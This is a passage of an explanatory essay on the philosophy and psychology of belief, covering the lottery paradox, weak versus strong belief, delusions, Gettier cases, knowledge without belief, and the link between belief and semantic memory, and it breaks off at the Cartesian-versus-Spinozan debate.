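Others deny that Sydney should believe of any ticket that it will lose. Nelkin, in *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality*, argues that such a belief isn't rational and that this has to do with the evidence for it being purely statistical. Sydney might also read in a newspaper that a local team won last night. Newspapers make mistakes, so her credence in the result may be only 0.995, which is lower than the probability that her ticket will lose. It still seems fine for her to believe the result. If that is right, no probability threshold can determine what it is rational to believe, because she may believe the less probable proposition and not the more probable one. Kyburg answered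 that everybody accepts many things that are supported only by their probability, and his main example was that the sun will rise tomorrow. *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox* (Nagel 2018) points out that nobody has found a straightforward way to separate the good cases from the bad ones by their logic or their probabilities.

Appealing to intuition doesn't settle this, because experts also disagree about what is intuitive. Nagel contrasts Julia Staffel, who finds it intuitive that one shouldn't believe one's ticket will lose, with philosophers who think the paradox is only interesting because one obviously should. Staffel asks why anyone would buy or keep a ticket they believed would lose. This argument is weak on its own. If the prize is £2,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is worth £2 on average, which is a good reason to keep a ticket that will almost certainly lose.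 Staffel's other point, that a ticket holder can rationally think she *might* win, is harder to answer, because "It will lose, but it might win" sounds wrong.

Most ordinary people disagree with Staffel. In a study by John Turri and Ori Friedman, about 80% of participants thought that a person considering a lottery ticket was justified in believing it would lose, but 90% denied that she knew it would. Nagel warns that some participants may have been judging whether the belief was useful, for example in saving her the price of a ticket, rather than whether the evidence supported it.

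A more radical reply is that belief and credence are separate states. On this view Sydney can have a credence of 0.999 that her ticket will lose without believing that it will, because she hasn't settled the question. She has settled that there is beer at home, so she leaves it off the shopping list without working out any probabilities. This has some appeal as psychology, since few people could plan an evening if they had to weigh up every possibility. But if both states guide what she does, defenders of the view have to explain which one prevails when they conflict. Suppose a friend offers Sydney a bet in which she wins £1 if the beer is still there and loses £10,000 if it's gone. If she relied on her belief, she would take the bet as a free pound, even though accepting it would be very unwise given her credence.

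### Weak belief

In 1961 Kyburg could assume that a believer has to be at least fairly sure. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that this is too demanding. They think believing something in the everyday sense only requires thinking it likely, and is compatible with relatively little confidence in it, while asserting it takes something closer to complete confidence. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* calls their view "currently popular" but criticises it.

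One argument that belief doesn't require certainty comes from how English speakers use "believe" and "think". "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds bad, while "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine. People also usually take "I don't think she's coming" to mean "I think she isn't coming". Verbs such as "want" work the same way, but stronger ones such as "need" and "be certain" don't, which suggests that "think" is one of the weaker verbs. It also sounds contradictory to say that Tim thinks it's raining but doesn't believe it, so believing seems to take no more than thinking does.

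Their most striking example is a race with three horses whose chances of winning are 45%, 28% and 27%. It seems fine to say "I believe horse A will win", although A will probably lose. This is also awkward for the threshold view. If a credence of 0.45 were enough for belief, a person with these credences would believe both that A will win and that it won't, since her credence that it won't is 0.55. Baumann assumes that thresholds never fall below 0.5 because otherwise a person could count as believing something she thinks less likely than its opposite. Defenders of weak belief can drop the fixed threshold and say that a belief has to be more likely than each of the relevant alternatives, which here are wins by the other two horses.

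This brings believing very close to guessing, and some philosophers have welcomed that. Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, is unconvinced. He recalls, in a story he warns he may have embellished, two baseball podcasters discussing a young player's first major-league turn at bat. One would only give percentages for the possible outcomes. The other predicted a walk, which wasn't the likeliest outcome, although the two seemed to agree on the probabilities. Clarke can persuade himself that nobody should add a guess to the percentages, or that guessing is like choosing a bet, so an unlikely guess is fine. Neither view fits the idea that a good guess has to be the likeliest answer.

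### Hedges and boosters

A more basic problem with the linguistic evidence is that "I think" and "I believe" often don't report a belief. Nagel notes that if a conspiracy theorist says "I think it was Bush who planned the 9/11 attacks", we hear him as saying something false about the attacks, not something true about his mind. Linguists have found that most uses of "I think" work like an adverb such as "probably". In a study by Gunther Kaltenböck, more than 80% of the parenthetical uses of "I think" were hedges of this sort.

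Speakers can also use the same words to make a claim stronger, by stressing the pronoun. "I *think* this ticket will lose" is cautious, while "*I* think this ticket will lose" sounds like a bold declaration from someone who knows something others don't. "I believe" has the same two uses, so it can introduce either a creed or a vague recollection of when a shop closes. Philosophers who test their intuitions on written sentences may imagine the stress on different words, and Nagel suggests that this could partly explain why they disagree about lotteries.

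Switching to other people's beliefs removes only some of this interference. If someone asks who Louise was with last night, "Henry thinks she was with Bill" is mainly a tentative answer about Louise.

Clarke adds that English has many other ways of attributing belief. To find them, he compared translations of a verse from Paul's letter to the Romans, in which translators render one Greek verb as "hold", "maintain", "conclude", "consider" and even "know". He then looked for everyday, non-religious uses and ran the tests for weakness on four expressions: "holds that", "maintains that", "has concluded that" and "is satisfied that". All four give different results from "believes". For example, "Tim isn't satisfied that it's legal to turn right here" doesn't mean that he is satisfied that it's illegal. One can also say that Tim thinks it's legal but isn't satisfied that it is, or that he has concluded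 that he can turn right but isn't certain. So English seems able to describe a state stronger than thinking something likely but weaker than certainty.

A fair objection is that "has concluded" implies more than belief, since people believe they have heads without ever having concluded it. Clarke accepts that the stronger notion may combine believing something with having weighed the evidence decisively. He also says he is defending the stronger notion against an argument, not proving it right.

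### The case for something near certainty

The positive case for strong belief is mostly about how people use beliefs. The person who says that horse A will win won't spend her winnings before the race. She can't take it as given that A will win and reason from there, whereas Sydney does this with the beer. If belief is the state that people use as a premise, then her state isn't belief, even if English speakers call it belief.

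A threshold of 1 would also solve the lottery problem. Sydney's credence that any given ticket will lose is below 1, so she doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose. And if several claims each have a credence of 1, so does their combination. The obvious objection is that hardly anyone is that sure of anything. Clarke and a few others still identify belief with a credence of 1, but deny that this amounts to certainty. One way to make sense of this is to let credence depend on the context. When Sydney is planning the evening, she ignores the possibility that her flatmate drank the beer, so her credence that there is beer in the fridge is 1. When the friend offers the £10,000 bet, that possibility becomes relevant and her credence drops. This describes how people plan, but it also means that she stops believing there is beer in the fridge whenever the stakes get high enough, even though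 she has learned nothing new about the fridge.

Defenders of strong belief can also say that people talk loosely about belief, as they do when they say it's three o'clock at two minutes past. But loose talk usually sounds wrong when the speaker states the exception in the same sentence. "The guests have arrived, but one of them hasn't" sounds contradictory, while "She believes it's raining, but she isn't sure" doesn't. That seems to me a good reason to think that English "believe" has at least a weak sense. It isn't a good reason to think that the state psychologists want to explain is weak, since a word's ordinary use can be looser than its use in a science.

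### Delusions

Clinical delusions are hard cases where confidence is very high. A man with Capgras delusion may say he is absolutely sure his wife is an impostor, whatever his doctors and family tell him, yet go on living with her. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler described patients who claimed to be kings or popes while doing routine work around the hospital.

People who believe something are usually disposed to accept what follows from it and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, to rely on it when they plan. If what the man with Capgras delusion says is true, his real wife is somewhere else and may be in danger, but he makes no plans to find her.

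Such cases also make it hard to say what his credence is. Judging by what he says, it seems close to 1, but judging by the risks he takes and the bets he'd accept, it might be much lower. He clearly feels certain and resists counter-evidence, but whether he also has a high credence is more or less the same question as whether he has the belief.

Gregory Currie has argued that delusions of this kind are imaginings that the person mistakes for beliefs. This would explain why the delusions can survive contrary evidence and have little effect on behaviour. Imaginings don't have to respond to evidence, and people who imagine a burglar downstairs don't usually call the police. People can also be wrong about their own states of mind, as they are when they deceive themselves. But it is hard to say how the mistake could last for years, or why a delusion should feel so different from ordinary imagining.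 Some delusions also affect behaviour. Some people with Capgras delusion have attacked the supposed impostor, and people who think that someone is poisoning them may stop eating.

Lisa Bortolotti took the opposite side in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009). She argued that delusions are irrational in much the same ways as ordinary beliefs, but to a greater degree. Many people keep superstitions and flattering opinions of themselves despite the evidence, and many act against what they believe. If such failures disqualified a state from being a belief, many everyday beliefs wouldn't count either. So she concluded that a state can be a belief without responding to evidence.

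The comparison works better for evidence than for action. A smoker who believes that smoking will kill her has an obvious reason to smoke anyway: she wants a cigarette. The man with Capgras delusion has no such obvious reason for not searching for the wife he thinks has been replaced. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie, who also defended the view that delusions are beliefs, replied that action depends on motivation and emotion as well as belief, and that these are often disturbed in people with delusions. This is plausible, but it needs checking in each patient, because otherwise any failure to act could be explained as a failure of motivation.

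Some later replies try to keep both the link between belief and evidence and the view that delusions are beliefs. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, separates the claim that beliefs *do* respond to evidence from the claim that they *ought* to. A delusion that doesn't respond as it ought to can still be a belief, but if Helton is right that believers must be able to revise what they believe, a delusion that a person can't revise isn't one. Flores's idea that other factors can mask this ability means that more delusions could count as beliefs. Treatment could provide some evidence of whether a patient had the ability. If medication calms him and he then changes his mind when his wife shows him their wedding photographs, he probably had it all along. If the delusion fades without his considering any evidence, its disappearance is very little evidence either way.

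### Conviction as a definition

Belief doesn't require conviction, though Connors and Halligan understandably include it in their definition, given their interest in delusions. A patient's conviction is mostly a feeling of certainty and resistance to contrary evidence, and neither is necessary for belief. Jones believed that Papa Clem had lost but barely resisted the evidence against it, and tacit beliefs come with no feeling of certainty. Importance is an even less plausible requirement, because most beliefs matter little to anyone.

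That leaves credence. A believer presumably can't be certain that what she believes is false, but it is hard to find a higher minimum that everyone would accept. In a race with twenty evenly matched horses and one slight favourite, the favourite might have a 10% chance, and defenders of weak belief would say that someone can believe it will win. People who think belief is strong would put the minimum at or near 1. If Nelkin is right about lottery tickets, even a high credence may not be enough. So "conviction" can stay in Connors and Halligan's definition only if it means taking the proposition to be true, which the rest of the definition already covers.

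## Belief and knowledge

Suppose Sydney's flatmate drank the last beer an hour ago. Sydney still believes there is beer in the fridge, but she doesn't know it, because nobody can know something that is false. Philosophers call knowledge *factive* for this reason. In symbols, K*p* (she knows that *p*) entails *p*, whereas B*p* (she believes that *p*) doesn't. When people say "I just knew the plane was going to crash" after it has landed safely, they are describing how sure they felt.

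A true belief isn't necessarily knowledge either. Suppose a man reads in his horoscope that he will meet an old friend on Tuesday, believes it, and does meet one. He was right, but he didn't know. The traditional analysis therefore has three conditions, which Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, set out more or less like this. A person knows that *p* if and only if:

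- *p* is true;
- she believes that *p*;
- she is justified in believing that *p*.

The idea goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*, which considers whether knowledge is true belief plus a *logos*, roughly an account or explanation. Justification doesn't have to rule out every possibility of error. Sydney's belief is justified because she saw the bottles last night, even though her flatmate might have drunk the beer since. If only infallible evidence counted, people would know very little. But if evidence can justify a belief that turns out to be false, it can also justify one that turns out to be true for some unrelated reason. Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexamples rely on this possibility.

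### True by luck

Here is a case like Gettier's, set in Sydney's kitchen:

1. Last night Sydney saw six beer bottles in the fridge. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, and she is justified in believing it.
2. Her flatmate had in fact already drunk the beer and, as a joke, refilled the bottles with cold tea.
3. This morning a neighbour with no room in his own fridge left a can of beer behind the lettuce. So there is beer in Sydney's fridge.
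4. Her belief is therefore both true and justified, and the traditional analysis implies that she knows there is beer in the fridge.
5. But she is right only because of the neighbour's can, which has nothing to do with her reasons. Most philosophers would say that she doesn't know.

If they are right, the three conditions aren't sufficient for knowledge. The case doesn't show that any of them is unnecessary, so it gives no reason to doubt that knowing involves believing. It does show that a person can't always tell by introspection whether she knows something or merely believes it. Sydney would think, feel and plan in exactly the same way if the bottles contained beer.

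An obvious repair is to require that knowledge not rest on a false belief. This rules out Sydney's case, because she relies on the false belief that the bottles contain beer, but it also rules out some real knowledge. If there had been five bottles of real beer and she had miscounted them as six, she would still have known that there was beer. Another repair is *safety*, which requires that the person couldn't easily have been wrong. Sydney could easily have been wrong, because the neighbour might have had room in his fridge.

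Critics of safety describe cases in which someone seems to know something even though she could easily have been wrong, and defenders reply that she doesn't know it. Zhao (2025) tries to break this stalemate with a dilemma in *Safety and Future Dependence*. If defenders accept that the person knows, they concede that unsafe knowledge exists. If they deny it, they may have to say that whether someone knows something now depends on what happens in the future, which is hard to accept.

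### Putting knowledge first

After philosophers had spent nearly four decades trying to repair the definition of knowledge, Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that they should stop looking for the condition that turns true belief into knowledge. He agreed that knowledge entails belief, but it doesn't follow that knowledge is belief plus something else. Everything red is coloured, yet nobody can say what to add to being coloured to get being red, except redness itself. Williamson thinks knowledge is similarly basic. He treats it as a mental state in its own right, and as the most general factive one, so seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are both ways of knowing.

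He then explains belief in terms of knowledge. Roughly, to believe something is to treat it as if one knew it. Sydney, who believes there is beer at home, leaves it off the shopping list, just as she would if she knew it was there. This makes the standard for beliefs stricter than truth, because a belief can happen to be true without being knowledge. Her belief in the cold tea case meets the truth standard but is defective on this view. The view also fits strong belief better than weak belief. Someone who says "I believe horse A will win" because it has a 45% chance isn't treating A's victory as something she knows.

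Williamson argues that knowledge can explain behaviour that true belief can't. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although the owners could return at any moment. A good explanation is that he knew there was a diamond in the house. If he had merely believed this truly, his belief might have come from a false tip that the diamond was under the bed, in which case he would have looked there and left. Critics can answer that the firmness of the burglar's belief, together with his other beliefs, explains his persistence just as well.

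Many philosophers also find it odd to call knowledge a mental state. If Sydney knows that there is beer in the fridge, she stops knowing it when her flatmate finishes the last bottle. On Williamson's view, her mental state then changes, even though she is at work and notices nothing. Williamson accepts this, and points out that many philosophers already think that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on her surroundings.

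### The unconfident examinee

On both Williamson's view and the traditional analysis, whoever knows something also believes it. Colin Radford challenged this in 1966 with the story of Jean, who feels certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, he thinks he is guessing, but many of his answers are correct, including the year Queen Elizabeth died. He concludes with surprise that he must know some English history. Radford thought that Jean had known that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it.

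The usual response, which David Armstrong gave in 1969, was that the case is too unclear to test a theory. Radford replied that perhaps it was clear, and that philosophers had trouble seeing this because they had learned the traditional analysis from a limited range of examples. If so, people without philosophical training should be more willing to say that someone can know something without believing it.

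Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this on passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison. Each participant read one story and answered one question, either whether the main character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

| Story | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death but panics in the last minute of an exam. She thinks she is guessing and writes "1603". | 87% | 37% |
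| Ben read in an email that a bridge is closed. The next day he listens to music and absent-mindedly drives towards it. | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet, a professor, has good evidence that athletes are as capable as her other students, and says so. She still treats them as less intelligent. | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has just watched a silly horror film about aliens that hatch in taps. She shouts "Don't do it!" when a friend turns on the tap. | 83% | 30% |
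| Tim has seen plenty of evidence that his wife is cheating on him, but he angrily insists that she would never do it. | 87% | 67% |

Across the five stories, 77% of participants attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The difference was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie individually. It was in the same direction for Ben and Tim, but was not significant.

Each person answered only one of the two questions, so nobody directly said that Kate knew the date without believing it. But if the two groups were alike, the share of people who would attribute knowledge and deny belief is at least the share who attribute knowledge minus the share who attribute belief. For Kate this is 87 − 37, or 50%. With only 30 people per question, each percentage could easily be off by 10 to 20 points, and people might answer differently if they saw both questions together. Even so, Radford's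 judgement doesn't look eccentric. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, ran four more studies and concluded that philosophers shouldn't assume by default that knowledge entails belief.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's own explanation draws on Gilbert Ryle's 1949 claim that "know" is a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. The blog discussion *knowing that p without believing that p* explains that knowing something is being able to get it right, while believing it is tending to act and react in certain ways, and that a person can have the capacity without the matching tendency. Juliet can give the right answer about athletes, and does whenever someone asks her, but most of what she does in class conflicts with that answer.

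### What kind of belief is missing?

Kate clearly isn't thinking, with any confidence, that Elizabeth died in 1603. But people know that 7 + 5 = 12 even while they are asleep. In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) therefore argue that knowledge requires only a standing, or *dispositional*, belief, which they define as information available to the mind for endorsement. They give three reasons for thinking that Kate has such a belief. She stored the date when she studied, and a moment's panic presumably hasn't erased it. Her "guess" is right because she is still drawing on the stored date. And her panic seems only to mask the belief, since she will probably remember the date once she calms down.

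Rose and Schaffer also ran new versions of the surveys that were meant to bring out this sense of "belief", and the answers then fitted the view that knowledge entails belief. This shows that many people accept the dispositional sense when a question points them to it. It is weaker evidence about what they originally meant by "believe", because people can be expected to say Kate has a belief if the question makes it clear that stored information counts as one.

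The reply works well for Kate, and also for Ben, who would remember the bridge if he stopped to think. It works less well for Juliet. She has the information about athletes available and endorses it out loud, so by Rose and Schaffer's definition she believes it. But she got the lowest score for belief of all five characters, perhaps because participants considered how she treats her students. A dispositionalist who counts all of a person's actions and reactions would probably call her an in-between case, as Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel do. Tim's case is harder still, because he rejects the thought of his wife's affair whenever it occurs to him. One could call his self-deception another mask, but it has lasted through two years of evidence, including a confession.

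In "Belief Through Thick and Thin" (2015), Wesley Buckwalter, David Rose and John Turri distinguished two kinds of belief. *Thin* belief is just representing something as true and storing it. *Thick* belief takes more, for example endorsing the idea emotionally or being ready to act on it and defend it. They argued that ordinary people have both notions and that knowledge requires only thin belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel quote a scene from a 1918 play by Eugene O'Neill that illustrates the distinction. A sea captain's ship went down three years ago and he was the first to hear of it, but he still watches for her. His son says that his father knows, "but he won't believe". On the thick and thin account, which seems a natural reading of the son's remark, the captain has stored the fact of the shipwreck as true but can't embrace it. However, defenders of the account could explain away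 any case of knowledge without belief by saying that only thick belief is missing, so they need a way to detect thin belief that doesn't start from the knowledge.

Baumann thinks that there is only one kind of state here but two thresholds. One is the degree of conviction needed for belief, T<sub>B</sub>, and the other is the degree needed for knowledge, T<sub>K</sub>. Either can be the higher of the two. His version of Kate is a nervous pupil who hesitantly gives the right answer about the structure of DNA. The pupil's conviction is too low for belief, but his excellent preparation makes up for this when we ask whether he *knows*, so his conviction falls between the thresholds:

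T<sub>K</sub> < conviction < T<sub>B</sub>

The order is reversed for Jones, who believed only for a few minutes that his horse had lost. Baumann says Jones didn't know it, because knowledge has to be more stable than that. He thinks it is impossible to know for just one second that Ulan Bator has more than a million inhabitants.

Baumann's account plausibly allows good evidence to make up for some lack of confidence. We ask whether people know things partly to find out whether we can rely on them, and a well-prepared but timid pupil may be quite reliable. But Baumann's minimum of 0.5 applies to both thresholds. Kate thinks she is guessing a year, and she would be unlikely to accept an even bet on 1603. If her conviction is below 0.5, Baumann's account implies that she doesn't know the date, whereas 87% of participants said she does. He could answer that she is more convinced than she feels,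 but that would rely on something very like Rose and Schaffer's hidden belief.

He also has to explain why "Mary knows that it's raining but she doesn't believe it" sounds so bad. He compares it to saying that Frank is cashing a cheque at the bank but isn't at the bank any more, where the second "bank" means a riverbank. This sounds absurd too, but nobody concludes from it that "bank" has only one meaning. The comparison isn't perfect, because the sentence about Frank sounds ordinary as soon as the speaker mentions the river, whereas the one about Mary needs a story, such as O'Neill's, before it makes sense.

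### Knowledge as stored information

In much of psychology and computing, "knowledge" means whatever information a person or machine has stored and can use, whether or not it is true. Engineers who find that a program lists Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil say that its knowledge base contains an error, not that the program has no knowledge on the subject. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the data structures inside an intelligent agent as holding its "world knowledge".

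Psychologists who use "knowledge" this way can define belief by adding something to it. Wyer and Albarracín (2005), in *Belief Formation, Organization, and Change*, treat belief as a person's estimate of how likely her knowledge is to be correct. This makes sense if Sydney's "knowledge" is her stored information about the fridge and her belief is how far she trusts it, but it sounds very strange to a philosopher, because knowledge that might be incorrect isn't knowledge. Airenti, Bara and Colombetti (1982), in *Knowledge And Belief As Logical Levels Of Representation*, also distinguished the two without appealing to truth, by putting them at different levels of representation.

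The psychologist Robert Abelson made the best-known attempt to list the differences. He was comparing whole systems of ideas rather than single beliefs, and he was partly interested in how a computer could represent them. Abelson (1979), in *Differences Between Belief and Knowledge Systems*, discusses seven features that seem in practice to mark out belief systems. To see what they amount to, compare a woman who thinks that her house is haunted with the plumber who looks after its pipes. (The ghost is not Abelson's.)

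| Feature | What it means | The haunted house |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconsensuality | People disagree about the ideas in the system | She is well aware that her neighbours don't believe in the ghost. |
| Existence beliefs | The system says that certain disputed things exist | There are ghosts. |
| Alternative worlds | It includes ideas of how things could be or ought to be | The house would be peaceful if the ghost had had a proper burial. |
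| Evaluative components | It sorts things into good and bad | The ghost is malicious, but the presence in the attic is kind. |
| Episodic material | It draws on particular events | She heard footsteps on the stairs the night her uncle died. |
| Unboundedness | It is unclear where the relevant information stops | A cold draught, a dream and a nervous cat could all be relevant. |
| Variable credences | People hold its ideas with different degrees of confidence | She is sure about the footsteps but less sure whose ghost it is. |

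The plumber's knowledge has few of these features. Other plumbers agree with him about where the pipes run, and nothing about the cat would change his mind. But Abelson adds that the distinction "is not absolute". Knowledge can have these features too. Physicists have disagreed about which particles exist, historians know many particular events, and doctors know that some tumours are worse than others. Every science includes some claims its experts are less sure of.

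The list also fits simple beliefs poorly. Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge is uncontroversial, includes no ideas about how the world ought to be, and doesn't judge the beer. By most of Abelson's criteria, it belongs with the plumber's knowledge of pipes. His features describe the subjects on which people talk about their "beliefs", such as religion, politics and the supernatural, but they don't distinguish believing a particular thing from knowing it. Someone could have knowledge about a controversial and emotional subject, or a false belief about pipes.

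### Understanding without believing

Griffin and Ohlsson (2001), in *Beliefs Versus Knowledge*, define knowledge as understanding or being aware of an idea. Someone who understands the claim that humans evolved from early primates knows it in this sense, and can then believe it, disbelieve it or have no opinion. On the traditional analysis, knowing something requires believing it, whereas on their definition believing something requires knowing it. People can easily know something without believing it in this sense, so a student who rejects evolution could still get full marks in an exam on it.

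Theories of learning often assumed that students who understand a new and more coherent theory will adopt it. Griffin and Ohlsson doubted this because people may hold some beliefs mainly for emotional reasons, in which case better arguments might make little difference. To see whether people would admit to such reasons, they gave 120 undergraduates at the University of Illinois at Chicago questionnaires about creationism, evolution, extrasensory perception, the idea that opposites attract, and life after death.

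For each topic, the students read a one-sentence definition, rated their belief from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"), and wrote down their three main reasons. They then rated how well five ready-made reasons described them. Two were about knowledge, such as that the belief came from examining the evidence, and three were emotional, such as that the belief was comforting. Finally, the students imagined seeing strong evidence against their view and rated how likely they would be to change it.

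Believers in evolution mostly gave reasons based on knowledge, while believers in creationism and the afterlife mostly gave emotional ones. Disbelievers showed the reverse pattern, with those who rejected creationism citing evidence and those who rejected evolution citing faith or feeling. Griffin and Ohlsson subtracted each student's score for emotional reasons from their score for knowledge reasons and correlated the result with how strongly they believed. The correlation was 0.73 for evolution. It was −0.68 for creationism and between −0.35 and −0.42 for the other three topics, so stronger believers in these relied more on emotional reasons.

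Students who relied more on knowledge reasons also said they would be more willing to change their minds, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.40 on all five topics. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because agreeing with some of the emotional reasons more or less amounts to saying that evidence won't change your mind. One of these reasons was "I don't need proof, I have faith that my belief about [topic] is correct", and another was about trusting one's heart over one's head. Griffin and Ohlsson also point out that nobody in the study saw any contrary evidence, so they measured only what students said they would do.

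The study also did not test how well anyone understood the theories. The 29 students who disbelieved evolution had all read a sentence defining it, and none asked for clarification, so they had at least a minimal grasp of what they were rejecting, but they may not have been able to explain natural selection. Griffin and Ohlsson suggested that beliefs based on evidence may help people understand an opposing theory by making it easier to see where the two conflict. Testing this would require measuring comprehension, which they left for later research.

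### Which do people attribute first?

In "Knowledge before belief" (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argued that people usually judge whether somebody knows something without first considering whether she believes it, and that the ability to recognise knowledge is more basic than the ability to recognise belief. Considering belief first would be natural if knowing something is believing it and meeting some further conditions.

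Part of their evidence comes from other primates. When chimpanzees compete for food, they take account of whether a rival saw where someone hid it. But in several experiments they failed to take advantage of a rival's false belief about where the food was. Children usually recognize first that a person who hasn't looked into a box doesn't know what is in it. Later, at about four, they can predict that someone with a false belief will look in the wrong place. Adults are also quicker to judge whether a person knows something than whether he believes it.

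A 2019 study by Daniel Horschler and colleagues came close to testing whether the animals are merely attributing true beliefs. Rhesus monkeys watched a person who could see a piece of fruit inside a box. While a screen blocked her view, the fruit moved out of the box and back in. If she still thought it was there, she was right only by luck, rather like Sydney with her neighbour's can. To judge by how long they looked, the monkeys no longer expected her to reach into that box, so they don't seem to treat a true belief as enough.

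But it isn't clear that the monkeys are thinking about knowledge either. They may only track whether the person still has a connection to the object, which ends when the object moves out of sight. Hannes Rakoczy and Marina Proft made a similar point in reply to Phillips and colleagues, arguing that whether children attribute knowledge before belief depends on what "knowledge" means. Young children may recognise a simple kind of awareness before they have the full idea of knowledge, which involves good grounds as well as truth. In another reply, Tobias Schlicht and colleagues argued that goals come before both knowledge and belief. A small child can predict that a hungry man will go to the cupboard because that is where the food is, without considering his mind.

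The order in which children learn these things also seems to vary, at least in tasks they answer in words. In a 2004 study by Henry Wellman and David Liu, American preschoolers found it easier to understand that two people can have different beliefs than that someone who hasn't looked in a drawer doesn't know what is inside. In a later study, children in Beijing showed the opposite order. Some experiments suggest that false beliefs aren't so hard to recognise. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues found that apes looked towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search. Similar findings with human infants go back to 2005, though other laboratories have often failed to repeat them. In 2015, David Rose concluded from the developmental research that children acquire the concept of belief before the concept of knowledge.

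Even if Phillips and colleagues are right about the order in which people come to understand knowledge and belief, knowledge could still consist partly of belief. A grandmother is a parent's mother, for example, but small children recognise their grandmother long before they understand what a parent's mother is.

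## Belief and memory: stored facts and remembered events

Sydney remembers putting beer in the fridge last night. She also remembers that the Swiss parliament is in Bern, but not when or where she learned it. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving argued that these are two kinds of memory. *Episodic memory* is memory of particular events in one's own past, and *semantic memory* is memory of facts and meanings, without the event of learning them. A fact can start out in both. The day after a geography lesson, a child may remember the teacher pointing to Bern on the map, but thirty years later she probably remembers only the fact.

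In 1985 Tulving introduced the *remember/know procedure*, a way of finding out which kind of memory someone is using. Participants study a list of words that includes, say, "lantern". Later they see "lantern" again, mixed in with words that weren't on the list, and say whether it is old or new. Those who say "old" then choose "remember" if they can recall something about seeing the word on the list, perhaps that it made them think of a camping trip, or "know" if they recognise the word but can't recall anything about seeing it there.

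In memory tests that ask participants whether they "remember" or "know" that a word was on a list, "know" isn't factive, because participants sometimes give either answer about a word that was never on it. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read out lists of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", and many participants later claimed to remember hearing "sleep", which had not been read out.

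Distraction during study affects the two answers differently. John Gardiner and Alan Parkin found that people who had to report the pitch of tones while they studied the words later gave fewer correct "remember" answers, but about as many "know" answers. Some psychologists still think that both answers reflect a single scale of memory strength, with "remember" at the strong end. Either way, participants choose between them only after judging that the word is old. So someone who answers "know" doesn't relive seeing "lantern" but believes it was on the list, just as someone who answers "remember" does.

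### Does memory concern the past?

Connors and Halligan suggest that memory concerns the past, which fits episodic memory but not semantic memory. Sydney can remember that the party is on Friday, and she can remember that 7 + 5 = 12, which isn't about any particular time. Seitz and colleagues mention the Christian belief that the Last Judgement is to come, and a churchgoer can remember that doctrine as easily as a date in history.

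Saying that memory always comes from the past distinguishes it only from new beliefs. To remember when the party is, Sydney must have learned it earlier and kept the information. She can believe that the fridge light has gone out as soon as she opens the door and sees it. By the next morning, though, that belief also comes from the past, as most standing beliefs do.

### Is a stored fact a belief?

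A semantic memory seems to be simply a standing belief. Sydney learned at school that the Swiss parliament is in Bern and has stored the fact ever since. When she wants to visit the parliament, the fact comes to mind and she buys a ticket to Bern. Psychologists would say that the fact has entered working memory, the small temporary store for whatever the mind is using. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a standing belief becoming occurrent in much the same way.

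But people also remember many claims they don't believe. An atheist who grew up Catholic may be able to recite the creed. Readers of Sherlock Holmes remember that he lives at 221B Baker Street. A historian of chemistry remembers the discarded theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. All of these claims are stored in semantic memory, as is the location of the Swiss parliament. None of these people is confused, and neither are people who understand a theory but reject it.

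A defender of the identification can reply that the historian has stored "according to the theory, *p*", which she does believe and is probably how she would put it herself, rather than *p* itself, the claim that burning things release phlogiston. This reply works only if the qualification stays attached to the claim, and it doesn't always. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) cites a 2006 study by Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio in which people picked up misinformation from fictional stories, even ones that were fairly easy to read. Someone who stored a claim as part of a story and later takes it for a fact has kept the claim and lost the qualification, so memory must be able to hold the claim without the qualification.

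Some memory researchers therefore speak of *tags*. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* describes one model in which a stored claim can be tagged as true, tagged as false, or untagged. The historian's memory of the phlogiston theory would have a "false" tag, and Sydney's memory about Bern might have a "true" one.

A belief can be a stored claim with a "true" tag only if the tag is more than another piece of stored information. An atheist who has memorised a creed could also memorise the sentence "All of the above is true" at the end of it, and he still wouldn't believe the creed. A computer file could contain that sentence too. Adding more content would only give the atheist more to remember without believing it.

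To count as a belief, stored information must also play a role in reasoning and action. A historian who doesn't believe in phlogiston can explain what it was supposed to do, but she won't consider it when putting out a kitchen fire.

If tacit beliefs count as beliefs, they are standing beliefs that a person hasn't stored as facts. So semantic memory and standing belief overlap a great deal, but a person can have either without the other.

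### Does understanding a claim involve believing it?

An atheist can learn a creed without believing it only if people can understand a claim without believing it. Descartes thought they could, but Spinoza thought that people believe whatever they understand, at least at first. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert tested these two views in an experiment.

Mandelbaum (2013), in *Thinking is Believing*, sets out two theories. On the *Cartesian* theory, people can consider a proposition before they accept or reject it. Accepting and rejecting use the same mental processes, so distraction should disrupt both in similar ways. On the *Spinozan* theory, which Mandelbaum defends, people automatically believe a proposition when they consider it. Rejecting it takes effort and can only happen afterwards, so distraction should mainly disrupt rejection.

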